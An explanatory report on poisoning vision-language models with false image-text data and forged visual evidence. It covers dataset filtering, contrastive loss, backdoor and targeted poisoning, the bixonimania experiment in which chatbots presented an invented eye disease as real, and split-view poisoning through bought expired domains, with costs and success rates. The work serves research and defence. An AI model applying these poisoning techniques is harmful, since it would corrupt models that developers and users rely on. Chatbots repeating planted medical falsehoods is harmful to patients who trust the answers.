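# Poisoned image-text data and fabricated visual evidence in vision-language models

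## How pictures and captions train a model, and how pictures reach its answers

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can ask it for the breed of a dog in a photograph or the total on a scanned invoice. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides such a model into three parts: a visual encoder, which turns the picture into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers); a language model, which produces the answer word by word; and a connection that lets the language model use the picture's vectors. The visual encoder often comes from an older and simpler kind of system. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Systems of this kind measure how well a picture and a text match, but they do not generate text.

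Both kinds of system learn from image-text pairs, most of which come from the web, where anyone can publish. Many vision-language models also look up pictures while they answer. A forged picture can therefore reach a model through its training data or through a search it runs when a user asks a question.

### From a web page to a training pair

The HTML tag that places a picture on a web page can include a short description called alt text, which screen readers speak aloud and browsers show when the picture fails to load. Some pages also print a visible caption under the picture. A program that collects training data stores the picture with either the alt text or the caption as an image-text pair.

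The captions are often poor. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example "front panel bracket cover for suzuki", from a widely used training set whose captions average 9.8 words. Captions from people who described a picture aloud for a minute or more average 169 words. Developers compensate by training on many pairs. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that, for CLIP, OpenAI ran about 500,000 search queries, took up to 20,000 pairs for each, and ended with some 400 million. OpenAI did not release that set, and most outside researchers turned to the open LAION sets, the largest of which has 5.85 billion pairs.

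Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2025) describe in *WAON* how they built an open dataset of image-text pairs. They started from six snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept the pages in Japanese, took each picture's address with its alt text or caption, and dropped captions with no Japanese characters. Then they removed duplicates, downloaded the pictures, and discarded any with a side under 150 pixels or the long, thin shape of a banner advertisement. They used a classifier to remove sexual content and a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that mostly survives rescaling and recompression, to find copies of a picture under other addresses. Finally, they used a CLIP-type encoder to score how well each picture matched its text, and dropped pairs that scored below 0.1, a threshold they chose after looking at 100 pairs. About 155 million pairs remained.

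No step in that sequence checks whether a caption is true, so a photograph of a flood with the wrong town in its alt text would most likely pass them all. Removing copies limits a forger somewhat, because it reduces a thousand copies of one picture to about one training example, but it doesn't filter out a thousand different pictures on the same theme.

Some dataset builders also rewrite the text. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) cut 2.9 billion raw pairs to 103.8 million for an open dataset meant for image generators. They removed near-copies, including cropped or mirrored ones, and blocked a list of domains. The blocked sites they name are stock-photo agencies such as Shutterstock and Getty, whose pictures come with restrictive terms. The blocklist does not address unreliable publishers. Several vision-language models then wrote new captions for every image.

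Replacing a picture's old caption removes any false words in the alt text, but false words inside the picture can survive. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite captioned a textbook diagram of a plant, it repeated the printed heading in full, and a captioning model would presumably also repeat the title and figures of a forged chart. *MindVL* (2025), which describes a model that takes images and answers questions, replaced captions only in pairs where picture and text matched poorly, so a false caption that fits its picture stays.

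Older cleaning methods could remove specific details from captions, whether true or false. Vo shows a news photograph whose alt text named a Pakistani worker, a hotel, the town of Balakot and a date in November 2005. In Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million pairs, this was shortened to "a worker helps to clear the debris" for privacy and simplicity. False captions usually get the place or date wrong, so the same rule would remove the false information from many of them, but it would also remove the details that make true captions useful as knowledge.

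*Mage-VL* (2026) describes a model whose developers used about 350 million image-caption pairs, including 265 million filtered from roughly a billion public ones.

### What the contrastive loss rewards

CLIP-type encoders learn by contrastive training. It pulls the vectors of a picture and its own text together and pushes all other combinations apart. In each step the program takes a batch of N pairs, turns every picture i into a vector v and every text j into a vector u, scales all vectors to length one, and computes a score for each combination:

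$$S_{ij} = \frac{v_i \cdot u_j}{\tau}$$

The number τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the differences count. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is then, for the direction from pictures to texts,

$$L_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S_{ij}}}$$

The fraction is the share that picture i's own text receives among all texts in the batch. A second formula swaps the roles of pictures and texts, and the full loss is the average of the two.

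A batch of three shows what this measures. The scores below are invented, with the temperature already worked in.

| | "a red bus" | "a lighthouse at dusk" | "sales doubled in 2025" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of a bus | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| photo of a lighthouse | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| chart with rising bars | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the bottom row, e⁴ is about 54.6 and each zero adds 1 to the total, so the share for the chart's own caption is 54.6/56.6, or 0.965. The chart's loss is therefore −log 0.965 = 0.036. The bus and the lighthouse each have a share of 0.936 and a loss of 0.066. The average loss is 0.056, and it is the same in the other direction because the table is symmetric.

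Now suppose that sales actually fell in 2025 and someone made up the chart. Every number in the calculation stays the same, because the formula depends only on the pictures, the texts and how well they match, not on whether the chart is true.

Suppose next that an honest editor puts the true sentence "sales fell in 2025" under the forged chart. The fit is worse, say 1 in place of 4. The chart's share drops to 2.72/4.72, or 0.576, its part of the loss rises to 0.551, and the whole loss to 0.228. The true sentence costs four times as much as the false one. (These scores flatter the encoder, which may well miss the difference between rising and falling bars.)

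Training does not discard a pair because its loss is high. It pulls the picture and text together with a strength proportional to one minus the pair's share. This is about 0.42 for the badly fitting pair and 0.04 for the good one, so the pull on the mismatch is twelve times as strong, and it continues until picture and text agree. This makes poisoning possible. A poisoned pair is an image-text pair that someone places in training data on purpose to change what the trained model does. In mismatched poison ("dirty-label" in papers), the text clearly does not fit the picture, but training pulls the two together anyway. In matched poison ("clean-label"), the text fits what a person sees, so checking the fit catches little.

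### From captions to an assistant

An encoder of this kind cannot answer questions. To build a model that can, developers join a visual encoder to a language model and train further. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI, 2026) lists the training phases as pretraining, instruction tuning, preference optimization, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Image-caption pairs, or material derived from them, can enter at each of the first three phases.

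In pretraining the model sees the picture and has to predict the stored text. With t for the words and v for the picture's vectors, Vo gives the loss as

$$L = -\sum_{i} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i}, v)$$

Each term is the probability of the next word, given the words before it and the picture. The model scores best when it reproduces the caption, even if the caption is false.

Instruction tuning teaches the model to respond to requests. Each example is a conversation made up of a picture, a question or command, and a model answer. Many of these answers are existing captions. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), in *FineVision*, merged more than 200 public datasets into 24 million open training samples. Where a source held only captions, they put a request such as "Describe this image" before the caption and left the caption unaltered. They also had AI models grade every exchange from 1 to 5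 on formatting, relevance, whether the question needs the picture, and how well the question and picture correspond. A fluent, relevant, picture-dependent description of a forged certificate could get top marks on all four.

Preference training works with two or more answers to the same question and makes the one judged better more likely. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes human annotators who compared candidate answers on a five-point scale and marked hallucinations, statements that a model makes up. Cheaper, automatic methods are common. For the open Portuguese model *AMALIA-VL* (2026), the developers found too little public preference data and relied mostly on automatic labels. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) scored each answer by how many of the objects and attributes in the picture's stored caption it mentioned. *DA-DPO* (2026) mentions another method, in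 which CLIP ranks the answers by their similarity to the image. All these automatic methods judge an answer against the picture or its caption, so if the picture is a forged chart, the preferred answer is the one that reads the forged chart correctly. A human annotator who knows the topic might recognize that the chart is false.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards tests answers for correctness, but only when a program can check them, for example by comparing the result of a calculation or running code. These checks seldom cover where a photograph was taken.

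### How a system looks up pictures

A model's training data has a cutoff date and probably never included a company's internal slides. Many systems therefore use retrieval, which means they search a knowledge base (a collection of texts and images) and give the model the best matches along with the user's question. If the model bases a factual answer on a retrieved image, that image is called visual evidence.

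Retrieval of images usually takes one of two forms. In caption-based retrieval, a vision-language model describes every image in advance, a text encoder turns the descriptions into vectors, and the system picks the image whose description lies closest to the question. In shared-embedding retrieval, a CLIP-type encoder, or a newer relative of one, places the question and the images themselves in a single vector space and compares them directly. For a question q, an image I and its generated caption c, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, write the two scores as

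$$S_{\text{caption}} = \text{sim}(E_t(q), E_t(c)) \qquad S_{\text{shared}} = \text{sim}(E_t(q), E_v(I))$$

where E_t encodes text, E_v encodes images, and sim is a similarity such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Who published the image does not appear in either score, and neither does its date. Like the training loss, they measure fit.

The answering model's input varies more than the two formulas suggest. In *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of system to search the earnings calls and slides of one large American company. Their caption-based system gave the answering model GPT-5's descriptions of the slides instead of the slides themselves, while their shared-embedding system gave it the slides. The systems that Liang and colleagues study search by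 caption or by shared embedding, but always pass on only the top-ranked image, without captions or other text from the knowledge base.

The difference matters for stopping forgeries. If a model reads only a description, it cannot inspect the pixels, so any forgery check has to happen earlier, when the system makes the description. If the caption is used only for search, a text filter can find nothing wrong with it while the forged detail still reaches the model in the picture. Lumer and colleagues found that direct image search raised mean average precision, a measure of how high the relevant items rank, by 13 percentage points, or about a third in relative terms. They tested only 40 questions, so the exact size of the gain is unreliable. Still, descriptions do lose detail from charts, which gives builders a reason to send the model the images themselves.

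Someone who uploads a certificate or a scan skips the search. The model is then in the same position as after retrieval, with a question, a picture, and perhaps nothing else to answer from.

### How long a falsehood lasts

A retrieved falsehood is stored in the knowledge base and can affect answers as soon as the system has indexed it. It affects the people whose questions retrieve it, and it stops affecting that system's answers when the operator deletes the entry. In a caption-based system, the operator must also delete the generated description, since the answering model may read only that. A system that searches the open web is harder to clean because the operator can block a page but not take it down, and copies may exist elsewhere.

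A falsehood in training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it. It then becomes part of the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Every user of that model, and perhaps of models derived from it, is exposed to the falsehood, but only those who ask about the subject will encounter it. Deleting the original web page does not remove it from the model. Datasets also stay in use for years. The English part of LAION-5B, which dates from 2022, supplied 46.3 million of the 103.8 million images in MONET, a dataset from four years later.

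The two routes differ most in how poisoned data can be removed. The reliable way to remove it from a trained model is to discard the poisoned pairs and retrain from the beginning, which is often too expensive for the largest models. Researchers have proposed machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods on poisoned image classifiers and language models. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned samples, which a real victim would be unlikely to have, and no method undid all the kinds of poisoning they tried. They did not test vision-language models, but removal is probably no easier there.

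Even retraining is unreliable if the developer's list of poisoned examples is incomplete. *Potion* (2024) points out that any poison left in the data will still work after retraining. *Position* (2026), a paper on loose uses of the term "machine unlearning", notes that a retrained model may also give the same answer when the information appears elsewhere in the remaining data. This could happen with a hoax that newspapers repeated before debunking it.

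### Forgeries and forgers

A fabricated image is one that someone made, edited or staged to show something false. Four kinds recur, and they fail different checks.

A fabricated chart displays numbers that nobody measured, or real numbers in a form that misleads. The useful check is to compare it with the underlying data, since there is no camera original and looking for traces of editing won't help. A forged document, such as a certificate, a medical scan or a court exhibit, relies on the authority of its supposed issuer, whose records can often show whether it is real. A staged or generated scene shows an event that did not happen. If an image generator made it, the pixels may contain traces of the generation. If actors posed for a real camera, the file is a genuine photograph of a staged event. A locally edited photo is real except in one region, which the forger picks because the answer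 to a question depends on it. Liang and colleagues use the question of how many toes a rooster has. A description of the whole picture will mention the rooster but probably not the number of toes.

A miscaptioned image is related to these but is a separate case. The photograph is real but its caption is false, as when a picture of an old flood circulates as today's. Image forensics finds no manipulation because the photograph is unaltered.

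Forgers differ in whether they control the picture, the text or both. The owner of a web page controls both the picture and its alt text. Someone who submits a photograph to a site whose staff write the captions controls only the image, and someone who can edit descriptions in a shared archive controls only the text. Liang and colleagues sort attacks on retrieval along similar lines. Several earlier attacks planted whole image-text pairs, one changed only the metadata, and their own changes only the image. A forger who starts with control of both can lose control of the text when a dataset builder or a retrieval system replaces the original caption with a generated one. This removes the false caption from a miscaptioned image, but a forged chart still has its false bars.

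Crawlers collect plenty of false material that nobody made to influence a model, including satire, outdated graphs, hoaxes meant for human readers, and incorrect captions. The training loss is computed the same way for these pairs as for poisoned ones. But someone who wants to change a model can choose the subject, number of pairs and wording with the filters in mind, and can try again after a failure. The term "poisoned" is best reserved for pairs that someone planted to change a model.

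Poisoned pairs can plant a backdoor or cause errors without one. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two attacks. In targeted poisoning, the attacker pairs a particular picture with captions for the wrong thing, and the trained encoder then misjudges that picture without any change to it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small patch, the trigger, to many unrelated pictures and gives them all captions for the same wrong thing. The encoder then behaves normally until it receives a picture with the patch, so the attacker also needs a way to get the patch into the picture at the time of use. The paper cites earlier experiments in which a backdoor needed as little as 0.01 percent of the training data and targeted poisoning 0.0001 percent, which is a hundred pairs and one pair,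 respectively, in a set of a million.

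## An invented eye disease with generated patient photographs

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, posted information about an invented disease online to see whether chatbots would repeat it. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much exposure to blue light from screens. The team could only publish on the web, as anyone can, and had no access to any company's training data or search index. Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT later described the disease as real, as did an article in a peer-reviewed journal.

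The team planted a patient picture along with the text. The experiment is good evidence that planted text can reach a chatbot's answers, but weak evidence about pictures, because the reported tests did not check whether the picture affected the answers.

### Two blog posts and two preprints

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the idea came from her teaching. Her students, mostly in medicine and psychology, knew little about where large language models get their data, and she wanted an example they could trace from a single casual mention to a model's answer.

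She also explained why she posted in several places. Developers of large language models draw heavily on the web archive Common Crawl, and she believed that their systems give extra weight to universities and named researchers, so she invented a university and a researcher. Crawlers can also reach blogs and social media, and she expected a word that appeared in several kinds of source to look more credible. She still doubted the plan would work, because she had not run a mass campaign, and she thought the blog mentions were too few and that some filter would stop the preprints.

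La Nación (2026) reports that she chose the name because it sounded ridiculous. "Mania" is a psychiatric term, and no doctor would expect it in the name of an eye condition.

The team first published two blog posts on Medium, one of them titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" and dated 16 March 2024. It then sent two papers to Preprints.org, a server for research that has not been peer reviewed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), credited to the invented authors Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, describes a program that supposedly recognizes the disease from photographs of eyelids with 92 percent accuracy, and it gives a prevalence of 1 in 90,000. According to the server's record, Preprints.org received the manuscript on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and posted it the next day. *Bixonimania* (2024), which followed on 6 May, describes a randomized trial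 in which four weeks of blue light supposedly deepened the color of people's eyelids by 15 percent.

The machine-learning paper claims to analyze millions of images, but its text doesn't refer to any figures. The patient picture appears in the trial paper, captioned "Stage 4 Bixonimania (no filter, taken 15 days into the exposure)". There was no patient and no exposure, so the caption is false regardless of where the picture came from. The picture was presumably AI-generated, as La Nación reports the lead author's portrait was.

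As training material, this picture and caption would count as matched poison, since a person sees eyelids and reads the name of an eyelid disease. But a crawler may not have stored them together, because the page has a second text for the picture, "Preprints 105593 g001", which looks like automatic alt text. A dataset builder who collected alt text instead of captions would have paired the picture with that text, which does not mention the disease.

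### The warnings, and where they stood

The results section of the machine-learning paper contains the words "this entire paper is made up", and its conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature". The participants in the trial paper are "fifty made-up individuals", and its title includes "r-BS design". The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". Both papers acknowledge funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, and the machine-learning paper also acknowledges a professor at Starfleet Academy for her lab aboard the USS Enterprise.

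A specialist had further reasons to doubt the papers. Both define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometers, which is mostly green to red light. The trial paper sorts its volunteers into Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to sun, has only types I to VI.

The explicit admissions that the papers are made up all appear in the body text, not the abstracts. The machine-learning paper's abstract gives the 92 percent and 1 in 90,000 figures in an ordinary scientific tone. The only clues in the abstracts are technical. Both give the wrong wavelengths for blue light, and the trial paper's also includes odd skin types. If a search system passed a model only the abstract or a short extract, the model never received the sentence that calls the paper made up. This weakens the common interpretation that the chatbots received the admission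 and still presented the disease as real. Missing text does not explain the server's approval, because the server had the full manuscript for ten days beforehand.

### What the chatbots answered

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several chatbot answers from April 2024 that the journal Nature had reported. Microsoft's Copilot wrote that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed the condition to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease. La Nación adds that Perplexity, an AI search engine, put the prevalence at one in 90,000.

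Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, and others from questions about discolored eyelids and blue light. Questions that name the disease are a poor test of whether a chatbot has encountered it before, because a chatbot can answer as if an unfamiliar name were real. Copilot could have made up everything in its sentence. Gemini's mention of blue light is harder to explain that way, unless the question had already mentioned it.

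The conversations that began with symptoms are better evidence. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described pink eyelids, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled those out, then mentioned long hours at a screen and the thought of buying blue-light glasses. The chatbot moved on to other conditions, such as hyperpigmentation, and eventually reached bixonimania. She had steered it heavily, and a patient who accepted conjunctivitis would never have heard of the disease. But the chatbot was the first to mention the name, which almost certainly came from the planted material or something that copied it.

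The accounts include examples of bad answers but not the total number of attempts, so the attack success rate is unknown. Osmanovic Thunström's description is consistent with one bad answer in three attempts or one in three hundred.

### A journal article, and the cleanup

On 27 November 2024, the disease appeared in Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) reported on 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes, at a hospital in Mullana, India. Patients with severe discoloration averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 for mild cases. Discussing this difference, they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the trial preprint.

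The claim fit their point about screens but not their own patients, whose discoloration they had recorded as brown, brownish black or bluish grey, never pink. How the reference got into the article is unclear. If a chatbot suggested it, one system's error became a source for others. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the article made chatbots treat the disease as more real, because a peer-reviewed journal now named it. That is plausible, and the article also reduced the disease to one sober sentence, with none of the jokes or admissions. But she does not compare chatbots' answers from before and after November 2024.

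The journal retracted the article sixteen months after publishing it. According to Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, the journal acted after Nature contacted it. In the notice, *Retraction* (2026), dated 30 March 2026, the editor-in-chief attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and a loss of confidence in the work as a whole. The three researchers disagreed with the retraction.

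Nature published journalist Chris Stokel-Walker's report on 7 April. Three days later, Preprints.org withdrew the trial paper, which had been online for 23 months. The entry for Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) is now titled *Withdrawn* and lists "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason. Smithsonian magazine reports that the server has taken down both papers. Their license let anyone copy and redistribute them, so copies may well remain elsewhere.

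In the replies the press quoted, neither Google nor OpenAI explained how the disease got into the answers. A Google spokesperson said that the company had always been open about the limits of generative AI, and that Gemini advises people to consult professionals on medical matters. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's technology had become "better at providing safe, accurate medical information".

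Despite OpenAI's claim of improvement, ChatGPT's answers about bixonimania were inconsistent in March 2026. One answer to Nature called it "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but an answer a few days later described the disease as real. Copilot's answers had also become more cautious by then, calling bixonimania not yet a widely recognized diagnosis, which still suggests that it might become one.

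### Search or training

Osmanovic Thunström built the experiment around training data, though she also mentions that chatbots now take in live information from the internet. The OECD incident database entry *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* attributes the false information to the chatbots' "training data and response generation processes". The entry's text is AI-generated and includes no evidence for this explanation.

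The dates suggest that the earliest chatbot answer drew on search rather than training data. Copilot reportedly described the disease as an intriguing rare condition on 13 April 2024, 28 days after the first blog post. The machine-learning paper reached the server two days after that answer and became publicly readable 13 days after it. Tangermann writes that chatbots took up the disease within weeks of the papers' upload, but this answer came before both papers. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine Bing and could look up pages as it answered. For the model to have learned about the disease in training, Microsoft or its supplier would have had to collect a post from mid-March, train a model on it and release that model within four weeks, which is very unlikely. If the answer relied on planted material at all, that material was almost certainly blog text found by search. The trial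 paper's picture came online more than three weeks after the answer, so it played no part unless the team had already used it in a blog post.

The dates are less useful for tracing the sources of the other answers. Perplexity is a search product, so it may have retrieved its figure of one in 90,000 from the machine-learning preprint, which gives exactly the same number. But the figure may well have also appeared in a blog post whose title is a question about how many people suffer from the disease.

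By 2026 the claim could have reached a chatbot through training or search. The posts and papers had been online for two years, long enough for developers to train new models on them, and search could still find them. ChatGPT's answer changed within days, but this doesn't show which route the claim took. Answering a question doesn't change a model's weights, so the difference could come from a search that ran only one of the times, different search results, an update in between, or the randomness with which a language model picks its words. A user sees only the product's name and the answer. Even when a chatbot lists web pages under its answer, the claim may have come from training and the model may have found the pages to go with it.

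It is also unclear why several chatbots began to describe the disease as a hoax soon after Nature's report. Search could easily explain the change, since a query for bixonimania now brings up news about the experiment, but a company could also have added an instruction or a filter. In either case, the correct answer would not prove that the model's weights are free of the false claim, and a model that learned it in 2025 might still repeat it when search is off.

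### What a controlled version would vary

A better experiment would change one thing at a time. The comparisons below would separate the explanations that the bixonimania case leaves mixed together.

| What changes | Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | invented diseases on the web against others kept in a drawer | the effect of planting, apart from a chatbot's habit of playing along |
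| Search | the same model with search on and off | what retrieval contributes |
| Training date | models with data from before and after publication, search off | what training contributes |
| Picture | the same text alone, with a matching photo, and with an unrelated photo | what the picture contributes |
| Warning | in the abstract, only in the body, or absent | whether the model receives the warning and acts on it |
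| Question | the name, typed symptoms, or an uploaded photo of eyelids | which users the false claim reaches |

A single disease is not enough for this comparison, because once a version with a picture is online, nobody can be sure that a chatbot has seen only the version without one. The researchers would need many invented diseases of similar plausibility, randomly assigned to be left unpublished, published as text, or published with a photo. If a chatbot hypothetically accepted as real 30 percent of the unpublished diseases, 70 percent of those published as text and 75 percent of those published with a photo, the text would add 40 percentage points and the photo another 5. With twenty diseases in each group, a 5-point difference amounts to one disease and could easily be due to chance.

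The uploaded photo matters because every question in the accounts of the 2024 experiment seems to have been typed. Typed questions would be a poor way to find out whether a model had learned to connect pink eyelids with the word "bixonimania". Showing the model a new photo of pink eyelids would test this directly. That test differs from sending a model a synthetic scan and asking for a diagnosis.

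Researchers could do most of this without putting anything on the public web. To test retrieval, they can put the planted pages into a closed search index and record which text and images the model receives with each question. The picture comparison depends on that record, because a photo can't affect the answer if the system passes on only text. (Other researchers have measured what a picture adds to a false claim, but with news scenes.) To test training, they can train two copies of a small open model on data that differs only in the planted pairs. Neither setup would reproduce a commercial chatbot exactly, but both would keep the forty invented diseases away from patients looking up their symptoms.

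## Buying expired domains to replace images in public datasets

A forger can plant pictures in a published dataset by taking over web addresses it already lists. Everyone who then downloads the dataset requests the forger's pictures, whereas Osmanovic Thunström's team could not know whether anyone would collect its posts about an invented disease for training. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how many such addresses were for sale and what they cost. They call the method split-view poisoning because the dataset's builders and later downloaders see different pictures at the same address.

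### Why the picture can change and the caption cannot

The large open datasets are tables in which each row has a picture's web address and its text, sometimes with details such as the image size, but not the picture itself. LAION, the nonprofit behind the datasets of the same name, explains in *Questions, answered* that it downloaded the pictures to score how well they matched their texts, then discarded them. Anyone who wants to train a model on the pictures has to download them again. CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion pairs from 2023, works the same way.

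Dataset builders have practical and legal reasons to distribute image addresses instead of copies. According to the page for img2dataset, the most popular download tool, the pictures in LAION-5B filled 240 terabytes and took ten machines a week to download. A builder who hosted copies might also infringe copyright or republish private material. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool. They also describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting them was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images". Distributing addresses does help such people in one way, because once the website deletes a picture, later downloads no longer include it.

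Because the dataset lists image addresses instead of storing the images, a stranger can swap the pictures. A domain's holder pays for a fixed period, and if they stop paying, anyone can register the name and choose what appears at its old addresses. The captions are stored in the dataset builder's table, so the buyer cannot change them or add rows. However, the buyer can read the table first and choose domains whose captions suit them.

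### How much was for sale

Carlini and colleagues used two data centers to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed to find it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names that resellers had already bought, because those are often slow and expensive to get. Then they ranked the buyable domains by how many of a dataset's images they accounted for per dollar.

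The percentages below are theirs, and the numbers of pictures follow from them.

| Dataset | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29%, or 6.7 million | 0.01%, or 230,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51%, or 11.3 million | 0.10%, or 750,000 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71%, or 2.9 million | 0.05%, or 200,000 |
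| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19%, or 140,000 | 0.12%, or 14,000 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04%, or 34,000 | 0.08%, or 2,600 |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48%, or 3,900 | 0.32%, or 190 |

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year could buy enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). The price is low because a single expired domain can host thousands of the images listed in a dataset. The buyer has to keep paying for the domains until people download the dataset.

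Older datasets tend to be more vulnerable, and three collections of celebrity faces from 2010 to 2015 have the highest shares. But age isn't the only factor, since COYO-700M has a higher share than CC-3M, which is four years older. A dataset can also be vulnerable from its first day. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release, 30 August 2022, and found that $1,000 would already buy 0.1 percent of it. Its builders had spent nearly a year collecting the pairs, which gave some of the earliest domains time to lapse.

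### Who was still downloading

A swapped image affects only people who download it after the swap. If everyone had downloaded LAION-400M in 2021 and kept a copy, buying its domains in 2022 would not help an attacker. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each one, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests. Their server returned "not found" for every image request, so nobody received a replacement.

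About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from search engines and other crawlers unrelated to the datasets. The researchers counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 percent of that dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six domains. At least half of its requests also had to be for that dataset. For CC-3M, these rules reduced the monthly count from 2,401 IP addresses to 64. Many of the remaining visitors requested the images in the exact order of the dataset's published table. Because that order is random, they were almost certainly using the table to download the dataset.

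By this count, people downloaded the datasets more than 800 times during the monitoring period, which the paper gives as six months in one place and twelve in another. An attacker who owned the domains could have poisoned every one of those downloads. The rule misses people who split a download across several machines with separate IP addresses, which is more likely for the datasets with billions of pairs, and people who download only a subset, such as the LAION pictures with high scores for visual appeal. Not every download leads to a trained model, and the logs do not record how many did.

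Hong and colleagues report a much larger number for CommonPool and its relatives, which were downloaded 2.2 million times from the hosting site Hugging Face, including half a million times in October 2024. These downloads contain tables of image addresses, so they do not show how many people then fetched the images. Still, they suggest that interest in such tables continued after the 2023 warning.

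### Looking for earlier attacks

Anyone could have bought these domains for years before the study, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different pictures. They had the original files for CC-3M, so they compared its pictures by visual similarity and found one such domain among those hosting more than ten pictures. A reseller had bought it and answered every picture request with an advertisement. When they compared the files exactly, they found two more, but in both cases the original owner had briefly let the registration lapse and had re-encoded the pictures.

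For LAION-400M, the researchers had only the CLIP vectors of the original pictures, not the files, so they compared these with the vectors of pictures they downloaded in April and August 2022. By August, 183 million of the 408 million pictures had changed at least slightly. They examined a random sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found nothing malicious.

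This is fairly good evidence against a large attack on either dataset before the autumn of 2022, but weaker evidence against a small one. About 4.2 million domains had at least one changed picture, and an attacker who replaced a thousand pictures on a few domains could easily fall outside the sample. The search would also miss a website owner who swapped their own pictures, or an intruder who swapped someone else's, because the domain would keep the same owner. The search ended before the researchers published the method and its price.

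### A thousand pictures in 408 million

Earlier experiments poisoned CLIP-type encoders trained on about 3 million image-text pairs and assumed the attacker could write the captions. Carlini and colleagues used LAION-400M, which is more than a hundred times as large, and tested an attacker who could replace images but not write captions. They replaced images only in their own copy of the dataset.

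The first test used ten everyday labels, such as "apple", that appeared in the captions of at least 1,000 images hosted on cheap expired domains. For each label, one unrelated picture replaced the originals in 1,000 of those rows. The encoder would then have been trained on the same wrong picture a thousand times, with captions that mention an apple. This is mismatched poison in the terms used earlier, but the forger wrote none of the captions. The second test used ten harmless pictures, each of which replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions LAION had marked as unsafe. The aim was to make a filter for sexual content, which compares CLIP vectors with a list of forbidden concepts, flag the harmless pictures. The domains for each test would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

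The share of the dataset behind each target is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{408{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00000245 = 0.000245\%$$

or about one pair in 408,000. (An appendix to the paper gives 0.000025 percent, which is ten times too small.) After training, the encoder gave the chosen picture the false label in 60 percent of cases, and the filter flagged the harmless picture in about 90 percent.

These percentages come from one trained encoder and ten pictures per test, so they represent six of ten and nine of ten. With so few pictures, the true rate for the first test could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 90 percent. The encoder's training data also contained all twenty attacks at once, with 1,000 swapped pictures for each target, or about 20,000 in total (0.005 percent of the data). Nobody trained an encoder on data containing just one attack. The number of poisoned pairs needed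 in general depends on the attack.

A CLIP score, which measures how well a picture and text match, might catch an unrelated picture captioned "apple" if someone computed it after the swap. But builders usually compute the scores before they publish the table. DataComp, a competition in which participants filter CommonPool and train encoders on what is left, supplies the scores along with the addresses. Several of its standard filters read the scores from the table, so they use the original picture's score for the swapped picture. Removing duplicates after the download works better against this version of the attack, since all thousand swapped pictures are the same.

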